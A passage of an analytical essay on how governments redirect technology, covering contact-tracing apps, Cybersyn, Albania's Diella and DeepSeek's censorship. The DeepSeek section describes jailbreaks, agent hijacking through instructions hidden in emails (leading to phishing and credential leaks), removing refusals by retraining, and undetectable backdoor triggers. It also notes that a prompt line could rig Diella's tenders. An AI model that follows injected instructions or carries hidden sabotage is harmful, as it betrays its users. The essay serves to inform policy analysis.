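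People who trusted the government were more willing to use the app mainly because they thought it was useful, and only slightly because they worried less about privacy. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an association between trust and willingness of about 0.28 × 0.53 = 0.15 through perceived benefits and about 0.39 × 0.07 = 0.03 through privacy concerns. If a government loses trust, people may therefore start to doubt whether its system works at all, even though the system's accuracy hasn't changed.

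These are correlations. The first survey took place after the disclosure or while people were still arguing about it, so Kang and colleagues can't show how far trust had fallen. Their sample also contained few people over 65 and few Malays.

They later interviewed 12 users. A 24-year-old woman felt that the government had betrayed her. A 56-year-old teacher was unmoved and thought that only criminals had reason to worry. He also argued that the government was too smart to abuse the data, because the consequences for it would be severe. Another woman preferred the token to the app because she could leave it at home. She would still count as a user in the adoption figures, even though a token left at home can't trace her contacts. Some of the lost trust could have led to behaviour like this, which none of the studies measured.

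The evidence from China is more limited. Huang, Hu and Chen surveyed 1,551 health code users in Wuhan and Hangzhou for *Privacy at risk?* and found that those who trusted the government more also felt their privacy was better protected. That fits the results from Singapore, but the survey did not compare opinions before and after the red codes in Zhengzhou.

*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao 2022) gives some idea of how such news might affect public support. It reports an experiment with 750 students in three regions on social credit, a set of schemes for monitoring and rating people's conduct. Support for the schemes fell significantly among students who were told how the state could use them for repression. The researchers think support is normally high because digital repression is invisible and targets few people, while propaganda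 and censorship hide the rest. The red codes were an exception because more than a thousand people could see them on their own phones and show them to others.

### How well correction worked

Both governments backed down quickly. In Zhengzhou, one depositor's family had green codes again on 14 June, a day after the story broke, and by 22 June five officials had lost their jobs or received other punishments. Singapore's government admitted its error within four days and introduced a bill within a month. One could reasonably conclude from these cases that states do redirect health systems, but that exposure stops them.

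In Zhengzhou, the red codes stopped the protest on the day it was planned, and turning them green afterwards could not undo that. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that the officials' punishments were internal party measures and that legal responsibility would depend on further investigation. In the official account, two local officials acted on their own. They had help from the party's stability department, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone more senior knew.

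Exposure also depended on the large number of victims. Earlier in 2022 a human rights lawyer had accused the authorities of changing his health code to stop him from travelling. A single person with a red code can't point to a pattern, and officials can blame a mistake. The documented cases ended quickly, but they are only the ones that somebody exposed, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

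The Singaporean government has a better defence. It argued that the police should not have to ignore evidence about a murder, and Balakrishnan pointed out that they can also obtain phone and bank records. Some political experts doubted that the government had meant to deceive anyone, since it would then have been unlikely to disclose the police's powers in Parliament. The prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, acknowledged in March 2021 that the government had made a mistake. In April 2022 Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* confirmed that the police had asked for the data only once, for the murder of May 2020, and had not used any since. That claim comes from the ministry in charge of the police, but it is specific enough that a leak could easily have disproved it.

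Singapore Policy Journal's *In TraceTogether We Trust* notes, however, that the new law dealt only with contact tracing. The police can still demand other data under the Criminal Procedure Code, and ministers can order agencies to share data in the public interest. If the health ministry introduced a diagnostic system and promised to use the results only for treatment, patients would have good reason to check whether the law also limits their use to treatment.

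Both systems have since lost their purpose. Liu Deliang, a Beijing law professor, said in December 2022 that the health codes should go when the epidemic was over, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why China's COVID-tracking QR codes raise surveillance concerns*. That month China abandoned its zero-Covid policy, and most public places stopped asking for a code. Singapore ended most TraceTogether check-ins on 26 April 2022 and closed the programme in February 2023. The 2021 law required public agencies to stop collecting the data and delete them after the pandemic, according to Asia Times. Once the data are deleted, the police cannot obtain them, whatever powers they have. Deleting old records would have done less to protect the depositors in Zhengzhou, because the officials who stopped them needed only their names and a way to change the codes.

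## Computers in government: Chile's Cybersyn and Albania's Diella

The Chinese and Singaporean health apps each did one narrow job. Chile and Albania put computer systems much closer to the centre of power, or at least announced that they had. In the early 1970s Chile built Cybersyn, a network for managing nationalised factories, and in September 2025 Albania gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister. Neither system has governed, though journalists described both as machines that would. The arguments about them are mostly about what someone might do with such a system later.

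### Factory figures by telex

By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over Chile's largest mining companies and 68 other private firms, and it was struggling to run them. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) describes how the parties in the governing coalition divided the management jobs among themselves. Many of the new managers were competent, but some were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from another party.

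Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post in the state development agency, asked Stafford Beer, a British consultant, for help. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to managing companies. He came to Santiago in November 1971 for a fee of $500 a day.

Beer modelled a company on the human nervous system. Each plant mostly ran itself and passed figures up to the company's director of operations. If the director could not fix a serious problem within a set time, an alert went to the planners and then to the government-appointed manager. Beer wanted the same arrangement at every scale, from the factory to the presidential palace.

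The plants sent their figures by telex, over a network previously used to track satellites. Beer turned output into ratios. For example, a cement works might produce 600 tonnes a day when it could produce 800 with its present equipment and 1,000 without bottlenecks. Its productivity would be 600/800 = 0.75, its "latency" 800/1,000 = 0.8, and its overall performance the product of the two, 0.6. Software compared each new figure with the plant's recent ones and estimated whether a change was chance, a single bad day, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. Managers could then get a warning before a trend became obvious.

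Cybersyn's computer did not set prices or production targets, or issue orders. The project had to share one of the government's few large computers, an IBM machine, and moved to a less busy one when delays exceeded 48 hours. By May 1973 only about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined the system in any form, though they brought in roughly half of the sector's revenue. A simulator of the whole economy remained experimental.

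Most people remember Cybersyn for its operations room. It had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests and screens on the walls, and it looked like the bridge of a spaceship. The screens were lit by slide projectors behind them, and designers drew many of the charts by hand. The room was a prototype in which nobody regularly made decisions, and Cybersyn as a whole "was never completely implemented" (Medina, 2011, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

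The telex network was the part of Cybersyn that mattered most. In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike, shopkeepers and professionals joined them, and the cities began to run short of food. Flores helped set up a command centre in the presidential palace, and officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where there was fuel. By most accounts they had only about 200 trucks available. Beer later wrote that a senior minister had told him the government would have fallen without these tools.

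The remark came from a grateful client and was reported by an interested party, and the strike ended in November only after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet. But the network was clearly useful, and Medina judges that it was more valuable to the government than the computer's processing power.

Cybersyn was also a case of function creep, because within a year a network built to manage factories was helping the government defeat a strike by its opponents. Most of the people who built it were glad of this, and many Chileans who relied on food deliveries would have agreed with them, but the truck owners had reason to disagree.

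### "Chile run by computer"

On 7 January 1973 the British newspaper The Observer ran a story about Cybersyn under the headline "Chile run by computer". It claimed that the government had started using the system in secret. The Chilean opposition press took up the subject, and the conservative weekly Qué Pasa told its readers that the governing coalition was controlling them by computer.

The two headlines reflect different fears. In The Observer's, the computer is in charge, like Colossus in the novel, while in Qué Pasa's it is a tool that politicians control. Qué Pasa's was closer to the truth.

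The label probably stuck for several reasons. The team had said little in public, so many readers first heard of the project from an article that called it secret. The operations room made a much better picture than a clerk at a telex machine. Chile was also bitterly divided and about to hold congressional elections, and the opposition had been accusing the government since 1971 of using legal loopholes to seize companies. Beer's vocabulary also contributed, because most people take "control" to mean command, while in cybernetics it means regulation of the kind a thermostat provides. The word was also part of the project's Spanish name, Synco, which stood for "information and control system".

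Beer answered in a lecture in Brighton that February. He argued that Cybersyn protected freedom because it left decisions at the lowest level that could handle them. The system warned a plant about its own problem first and alerted the ministry only if the plant failed to solve it. He also rejected the choice between centralisation and decentralisation, arguing that any organism needs some of both.

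Some critics thought he was claiming too much. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, wrote to New Scientist that Chile could not possibly have built such a system in the time and with the machines it had, and that this was fortunate for Chile.

Beer's answer describes the design, but Medina notes that Beer's chain of management does not match how the nationalised firms are known to have worked. Allende had insisted on worker participation, but the engineers who modelled the plants often dealt with the managers and ignored the workers.

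### The same network under another government

The main safeguard in Beer's design was the set time that each level had to solve its own problems. Somebody had to set it, and somebody else could change it. Imagine 400 plants that each send ten figures a day, with software that flags 1% of them. That makes 40 warnings, and if the plants deal with 36 of them in time, the ministry sees four. A minister who cuts the time allowed to zero sees all 40, and one who asks for the raw figures sees 4,000. The machines stay the same, and nobody on the factory floor would notice. (The numbers are invented.)

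A government could also use the figures themselves against workers. Medina mentions employee attendance as a figure that a plant might report. A government that wants contented workers would see a fall in attendance as a sign of low morale, but one that wants to break the unions could use it to find where a strike has begun.

In an April 1973 paper, Beer warned that if officials took over the tools without the new organisation around them, they could turn the tools into instruments of oppression. But that organisation is a weak safeguard, because a government bent on oppression would change it first.

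The participants' stories show how much depended on who was in charge. Flores told Medina that he hadn't needed to convince anyone to start the project because he had the power to do it himself. Beer liked to tell how he explained the model to Allende, and how, when he reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, the people." The story suggests that Allende equated his own control of the system with the people's. That is a generous assumption even about an elected president, and it could not be true of the general who replaced him.

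After the coup of 11 September 1973, Augusto Pinochet's military government imprisoned Flores, and soldiers destroyed the operations room. The dictatorship hunted its opponents with lists, informers and torture. It had little use for a quarter-built system for managing state factories, many of which it wanted to sell. The coup therefore didn't test Cybersyn's design, and the case doesn't show that the design protected anyone.

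Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) incorrectly states that officers found Cybersyn's operations room in the presidential palace. The room was in another building in Santiago, and Allende had asked for it to be moved only days before the coup. The article also describes Cybersyn as a way for "powerful men" to make decisions about production and labour in real time. This is a better criticism than The Observer's because it focuses on the men making those decisions.

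### Albania's minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use e-Albania, the government's online portal. Government figures reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* show 972,000 interactions by that September and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal.

AKSHI, Albania's national agency for the information society, built and runs the Diella chatbot. The chatbot uses OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025). The news site DESIblitz reports that AKSHI fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT model, but does not say which version. After Diella became a minister, the government gave no details of the training data, code or human supervision, according to the German broadcaster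 DW.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella in September 2025, when he presented his fourth government. He promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", DW reports. According to the Indian news site Firstpost, he planned to move the awarding of contracts "step-by-step" from the ministries to the AI.

The detailed plans for Diella were more modest. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault lists four tasks: helping to draft the terms of a tender, setting the criteria for bidders, fixing price limits and checking documents. A human expert would review the AI's recommendation at each stage before it became official.

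Diella was made a minister to keep public tenders free of corruption, but it does not appear to have decided any so far. More than a year after taking office, it was still mainly helping people with forms. In September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that her colleagues had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). That November, Rama announced that citizens could obtain 19 services on e-Albania by speaking to Diella (Tv Klan, *Kryeministri Rama*). The government also released a video in which the avatar presented a new model of centralised procurement (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

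Some Albanians soon doubted that Diella would end corruption. "Even Diella will be corrupted in Albania," one Facebook user wrote, and another expected the stealing to continue with Diella taking the blame, according to the Tirana Times. Opposition members of parliament were angry when the government played them a recorded speech in which the avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption. A few Facebook comments don't show what most Albanians thought, and the opposition would probably have disliked any minister Rama appointed.

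The actor Anila Bisha had a more personal complaint, because Diella has her face and voice. She says her contract allowed the state to use them only for the assistant on e-Albania, and that nobody asked her about using them for a minister. If she is right, this is the first documented case of function creep at Diella. The Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she sued the government and asked the court to block the avatar. DW reports that she also wants €1 million in damages. The government calls the lawsuit meaningless.

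### Who answers for Diella

A presidential decree made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, as translated in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. But the decree does not settle who is responsible for a particular decision. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister in the constitutional sense has to be a physical person who is accountable to citizens.

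Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two decrees. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister duties that the constitution does not mention. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later.

The court held that it could not review the decrees in the way the opposition wanted, because they addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rules. It also found that Diella was a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and not a member of the cabinet. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the judges therefore never confirmed the appointment as constitutional. Two of them dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën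 për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

So the government won the case, but Diella is not legally a minister. The court's general remarks may matter more. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that responsibility for anything done through an AI system stays with the public body or official who holds the legal power to do it. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also asked for a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if somebody might be manipulating its data.

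This answer is clear, but it doesn't ensure that anyone would detect tampering. If a road agency signs a tender whose criteria Diella drafted, the agency is legally responsible, even though the people who could have tampered with the criteria work at AKSHI or one of its suppliers. The official who signs would see only a plausible list of requirements. Prosecutors could still go after whoever tampered with the criteria, but only after somebody noticed.

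### An official who cannot take a bribe

A serious argument for Diella is that a program has no relatives to employ and no personal use for bribes. It can also apply the same criteria to every bidder and record each step. Many Albanians have had to deal with officials who did neither, and the European Commission regularly criticises the country's public procurement.

But people also use the four tasks planned for Diella to rig tenders. A corrupt official can usually favor a company through the tender criteria without breaking any rules. For example, he can require bidders to have built three bridges of a certain length in the past five years, knowing that only one company has, and follow the rest of the procedure correctly. One line in Diella's system prompt, or a few hundred fine-tuning examples, could make it produce such criteria repeatedly.

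In a hypothetical example, a tenth of the officials who award contracts are corrupt. If all officials handle similar sums, about 10% of spending is lost. If one system drafts every tender instead, there is some probability c that a group of insiders captures it. Rigging every contract would be foolish, so they rig only the largest ones, which are worth half of all spending. The expected loss is then 50% × c, which is less than 10% as long as c is below 20%, so in that case the system is the better choice.

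That margin is generous, and Diella would pass in many countries. In Albania, however, special anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that runs it. They allege that people in charge there rigged tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros, supposedly in return for bribes. They have charged the director general and placed her under house arrest, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets, ABC Color reports. These are accusations, and nothing so far indicates that anyone misused Diella itself. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which the charges alone do not establish. Still, an Albanian could reasonably put c well above 20%.

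Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the Spanish news agency EFE that an AI is only as reliable as the people who run it. At a conference in Berlin, Rama said, half jokingly, that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", but loyalty to him would not make Diella incorruptible.

Outside checks could address this objection. AKSHI's director of AI says the agency logs and monitors everything, and a log would help if another institution kept it. An outsider could also count how many companies qualify under each set of criteria and look closely whenever only one does. These checks don't require anyone to understand how the model works, but they do require the government to publish the criteria and every change to the instructions, and to give up some control over a system it has advertised as beyond anybody's influence.

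There is much less reason to fear that Diella will act on its own. The planned system only makes recommendations, which an official has to approve. The official may start approving them without reading them, but that would be the official's carelessness. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports a related worry that politicians will use the avatar as a scapegoat for unpopular decisions. If enough of them do, people may come to believe that nobody controls the machine, because those who control it benefit from encouraging that belief.

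### Confidence in AI and in whoever governs

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 60% wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27% accepted one (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

The same people were much more comfortable with other government uses of AI, with 70% accepting at least a small role for it in searching for fraud in benefit claims and 61% in identifying crime suspects. Most of them presumably did not expect to be investigated themselves. By this measure, Rama made his project harder to accept by calling it a minister, because the title implies that it governs, whereas checking bids for irregularities is close to the fraud search that most Americans accept.

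People are also more willing to let AI assist with a decision than make it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, published in September 2026, reports a survey of 5,154 adults conducted that summer. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. About half would keep it out of these decisions entirely. For parole, 26% would let it assist without making the final decision, and for hiring, 34% would.

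In late 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, under Donald Trump, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident. Overall confidence barely moved and stood at 46%.

The obvious explanation for these shifts is that people trust AI more when their own side is in power. Trust in the federal government has long followed this pattern, rising among supporters of the party that wins the White House and falling among the losers. Chance is a poor explanation, because the shifts were 11 and 12 points, and random sampling would account for only three or four if each party made up about a third of the sample. A general change of mind about AI doesn't fit either, because it would have moved both parties in the same direction. If partisanship explains the shifts, many respondents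 see AI partly as a tool of whoever governs, which is close to a fear of redirection.

But there are other explanations. Several technology executives grew friendlier with Trump in this period, so Democrats may have been reacting to the companies. Some people may also have changed party. If men who like AI moved to the Republicans, the Republican figure would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI. As far as the published account shows, the survey questioned different people each time, so it can't separate these possibilities. It also covers only one change of president. The project has collected three waves of data, and the middle one could help, since a sudden jump soon after January 2025 would suggest more strongly than a slow drift that the presidency was the cause.

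The sample is also a weakness, because the company that ran the survey online filled quotas for age, sex, race and region instead of drawing people at random. The usual margins of error are therefore only a rough guide. The wording is ambiguous too. A person who doubts that AI will "act in the public interest" could be thinking of a biased program, a greedy company, the president or a machine out of control.

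Governments don't gain much public confidence just by holding office. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults polled in May 2026 thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure the appropriate use of AI. Democrats and independents mostly shared this doubt, and Republicans were divided even though their own party held the presidency. The question was about whether the government would police AI, not whether it would misuse AI itself, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "appropriate" meant. Large majorities also thought that AI companies, which the government is supposed to restrain, were promoting the technology to gain power for themselves.

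Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI. Republicans who have recently become more confident in AI apparently still want it restrained, perhaps because they expect the other party to return to power.

None of these surveys included Albanians, who may well weigh the risks and benefits differently, since an official that can't take a bribe is worth more in a country where many officials do. But Albania has elections too, and the winner would take over the ministries and, with them, a system that drafts every tender. Any government that introduces such a system should be careful with overall poll figures, because they can hide opposite changes within the parties. Confidence among Americans stayed at 46% while Democrats and Republicans switched which party was more confident.

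## Fear of another state's AI: DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek suddenly had one of the most popular chatbots in the United States. Americans who distrust AI because of who governs in Washington can wait for the next election, but nobody can vote out the Chinese Communist Party.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on several tests it came close to OpenAI's best model of this kind. DeepSeek's app was free, and anyone could download R1's weights. Within a week the app topped Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

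If a Canadian company had released the same model at the same price, investors would have worried just as much, but governments would mostly have been pleased. DeepSeek is Chinese, however, and the quality of its model added to governments' worries because a good, free chatbot gives whoever controls its answers a large audience.

### Filters and training

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Their services may not produce content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article prohibits material that many democracies also restrict, such as terrorist propaganda and incitement to ethnic hatred. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules cover services for the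 public in mainland China, so a company that served only foreigners would be exempt, but DeepSeek offers its models in China and abroad.

A technical standard from 2024 requires a company to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and in a test the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. A second bank contains questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse at most 5% of these. To comply, a company's chatbot therefore has to discuss the political system in an acceptable way rather than stay silent about politics.

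DeepSeek can control its AI's answers on politically sensitive subjects with filters or through training. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the company's servers monitor questions and answers in its app, and interrupt or overwrite those on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A filter may remove a frank answer that the model has already written. Fine-tuning instead trains the model to give the official answer. Someone who downloads R1 gets the fine-tuned model without the filters.

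*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, through DeepSeek's interface for programmers. Some topics produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied the censorship that remains in the downloaded model. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, discarded any that one of three other models flagged as harmful, and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English. This total therefore doesn't show how often R1 censors. R1 gave a stock pro-China answer to 97.3% of the questions and refused the other 2.7%, skipping its usual written reasoning in both cases. The large share of stock answers fits a standard that penalises refusals, though this is a guess about DeepSeek's reasons.

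R1 had to be compared with other models to show which refusals were specific to it. An older set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects was a poor test because many of them asked for something harmful, which led an OpenAI model to refuse about 83% of the set too.

### A better model that answered less

DeepSeek released an update to R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025. In tests by CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, the update solved 44.6% of software engineering problems, compared with 25.4% for the original R1. It scored 81.3% on a set of difficult science questions, up from 72.6%. These results appear in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which also lists older models.

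In one test, DeepSeek's newer models gave fewer complete answers to sensitive political questions about China. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, reports that SpeechMap.ai asked several models 50 such questions and used another AI model to grade the answers. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's V3 model from December 2024 answered 52% completely, the original R1 answered 30%, and the updated R1 answered 2%, or one question.

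DeepSeek's models were redirected while otherwise getting better, but it is less clear who wanted the change. China Media Project thinks DeepSeek's success attracted the Party's attention. The company's head, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier on the day of R1's release and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting the model for their services. But the first drop, from 52% to 30%, came in a model that DeepSeek had finished before these events. The company may also have made the later version stricter on its own initiative, to keep its government customers.

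Most foreigners would not have noticed, because in English the update was slightly more open than the original. CAISI found a similar split in Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese company's model, whose answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, describes an audit in which DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers repeated Kremlin claims. The audit used only seven questions, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

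### What the US government measured

CAISI published the best-known official test of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises it. The test compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The table's rates for political narratives come from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), and the name of the cheaper model comes from Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

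| What CAISI tested | DeepSeek | American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacking of agents | 12 times as likely (R1-0528) | – |
| Misleading Party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Misleading Party narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Cost for similar performance | – | 35% less (GPT-5 mini) |

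A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. In a simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and passed on login details.

These weaknesses are serious, but they don't show that the Chinese state put them there or would benefit most from them, because any criminal can use a jailbreak. The main propaganda finding, that DeepSeek echoed four times as many misleading narratives, compares two fairly small numbers. When asked sensitive questions in English, V3.1 echoed such a narrative about one time in twenty.

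The people who presented the results had an interest in them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates. His department includes NIST and promotes American exports. The government's AI Action Plan had ordered the test, and CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government. Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft, and that it turned open science into a security scare. Hartford is not neutral either, since he is known for making uncensored versions of open models.

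CAISI's later work suggests that it is willing to report favorable results for Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found the new DeepSeek model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that no publicly available attack had hijacked that Chinese model. The weaknesses found in 2025 are therefore not a permanent feature of Chinese AI. But the V4 evaluation gave no results for hijacking or censorship, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed either problem.

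Beijing also influences American models more than the comparison implies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in Nature in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. If the language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The researchers also trained an older Meta model further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, after which its answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

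This could have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic intending it, and the study doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated their models. A state that controls what people publish in a language also influences AI models trained on text in that language. Some of DeepSeek's bias may also come from such text, which would make it harder to tell how much the company added on purpose.

Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, including DeepSeek's, for material criticising politicians. On average they refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers against Xi but wrote all five against Donald Trump. But the models varied widely, and two refused nothing.

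### What published weights change

People who run R1 on their own computers send no data to China, avoid the app's filters and keep the same model even if DeepSeek later releases a more obedient one. In this respect, they are better protected against someone later redirecting their model than people who use an American model that runs on its supplier's servers.

Anyone can also retrain the copy. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove the censorship. *Six misconceptions* describes another method, in which developers find the parameters most closely linked to censorship and edit or remove them. The developers report that the altered model no longer refuses political questions and loses little of its ability. Naseh and colleagues used a jailbreak to get past the censorship in about 98% of their samples without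 changing the weights.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* is more pessimistic. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models had trouble removing the Party's "information guidance", a policy of steering public opinion instead of just suppressing statements. These results may be compatible, because refusals are easier to detect than omissions. A developer can collect a thousand refusals and train the model to answer, but only someone who knows the facts will notice that a fluent, polite answer about Tibet leaves out two important ones. *Six misconceptions* similarly describes R1's censorship as neither permanent nor a detachable layer over a neutral core.

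The freedom to retrain a model is also risky, because the methods that remove its refusal to discuss Tiananmen can remove its refusal to help with a cyberattack as well. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts an open model can get around its safeguards.

Outsiders also can't tell from a model's published weights what it will do. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, warned Congress that developers can build backdoors into AI models and that nobody has a good way of detecting them. Suppose a model writes faulty code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of finding the fault. Testing could therefore miss deliberate sabotage altogether, even though it can reveal ordinary political bias fairly easily.

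### Three reasons for a ban

Governments reacted to DeepSeek within weeks. The worries behind their measures differ, as do the remedies, although the measures are often grouped together as bans on Chinese AI.

Most of the early measures against DeepSeek concerned data. DeepSeek stores its app's data on servers in China, where a 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January 2025, after DeepSeek claimed that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads from February to April and found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems over security risks. This is a fear of function creep, like the one about TraceTogether in Singapore, but it concerns another country's police. It's a good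 reason not to paste a patient's records into the app, but it doesn't apply to a copy of the model that runs on the hospital's own computers.

Propaganda is a weaker reason for a government ban, since citizens of a democracy are free to read Chinese state newspapers. But a pupil who asks a school's chatbot about Taiwan may not know that it runs on a Chinese model, whereas readers of China Daily know who publishes it. Labelling the chatbot would solve part of this problem. Running a private copy of the model would not help much, because the bias is in the weights.

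Sabotage would be the most harmful of the three but has the least evidence behind it. Fist thought the risk to national security was probably not acute as long as people used Chinese models only in chatbots. The risk grows when a model writes software for a power company or acts as an agent in a ministry. In such cases, a ban can be reasonable even without evidence of a backdoor, because testers might miss one and the damage could be large. But the same reasoning would let any country ban any foreign model, including American ones.

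### What Washington asks of its own suppliers

Two months before CAISI criticised DeepSeek's political answers, Trump signed an order about those of American models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, dated 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful, which includes putting historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

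A supplier can meet the second principle by being open about such judgements, for instance by disclosing its system prompt. The order tells officials to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, it can lose the contract and has to pay for removing the system. Officials can make exceptions for national security systems.

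Trump defended the order by saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself makes a better case, citing an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, which is plainly an error, and one a developer introduced on purpose. It also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market but has a duty to choose carefully what it buys.

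Brookings, an American think tank, asks whether the order invites discrimination. It calls Trump's position the inverse of Joe Biden's. Biden's order warned that AI could deepen inequality and required safeguards against unlawful bias. Critics can point out that Trump's order demands neutrality but names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", as a threat. Under that heading it lists the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A supplier might wonder whether its model may still explain that diagnostic AI often works worse on dark skin. The principle of truthfulness should protect that answer, but the agency decides whether the supplier has complied.

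The Chinese rules reach much further than Trump's order. They apply to every chatbot for the Chinese public, usually before launch, and a company that ignores them can't legally operate. An American company can ignore Trump's order if it gives up federal customers, and its other users keep the same model. But a developer may not want to maintain two versions, so the government's requirements for the models it buys could change the answers for everyone. Trump seemed to want this, since he also encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

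### Rivals

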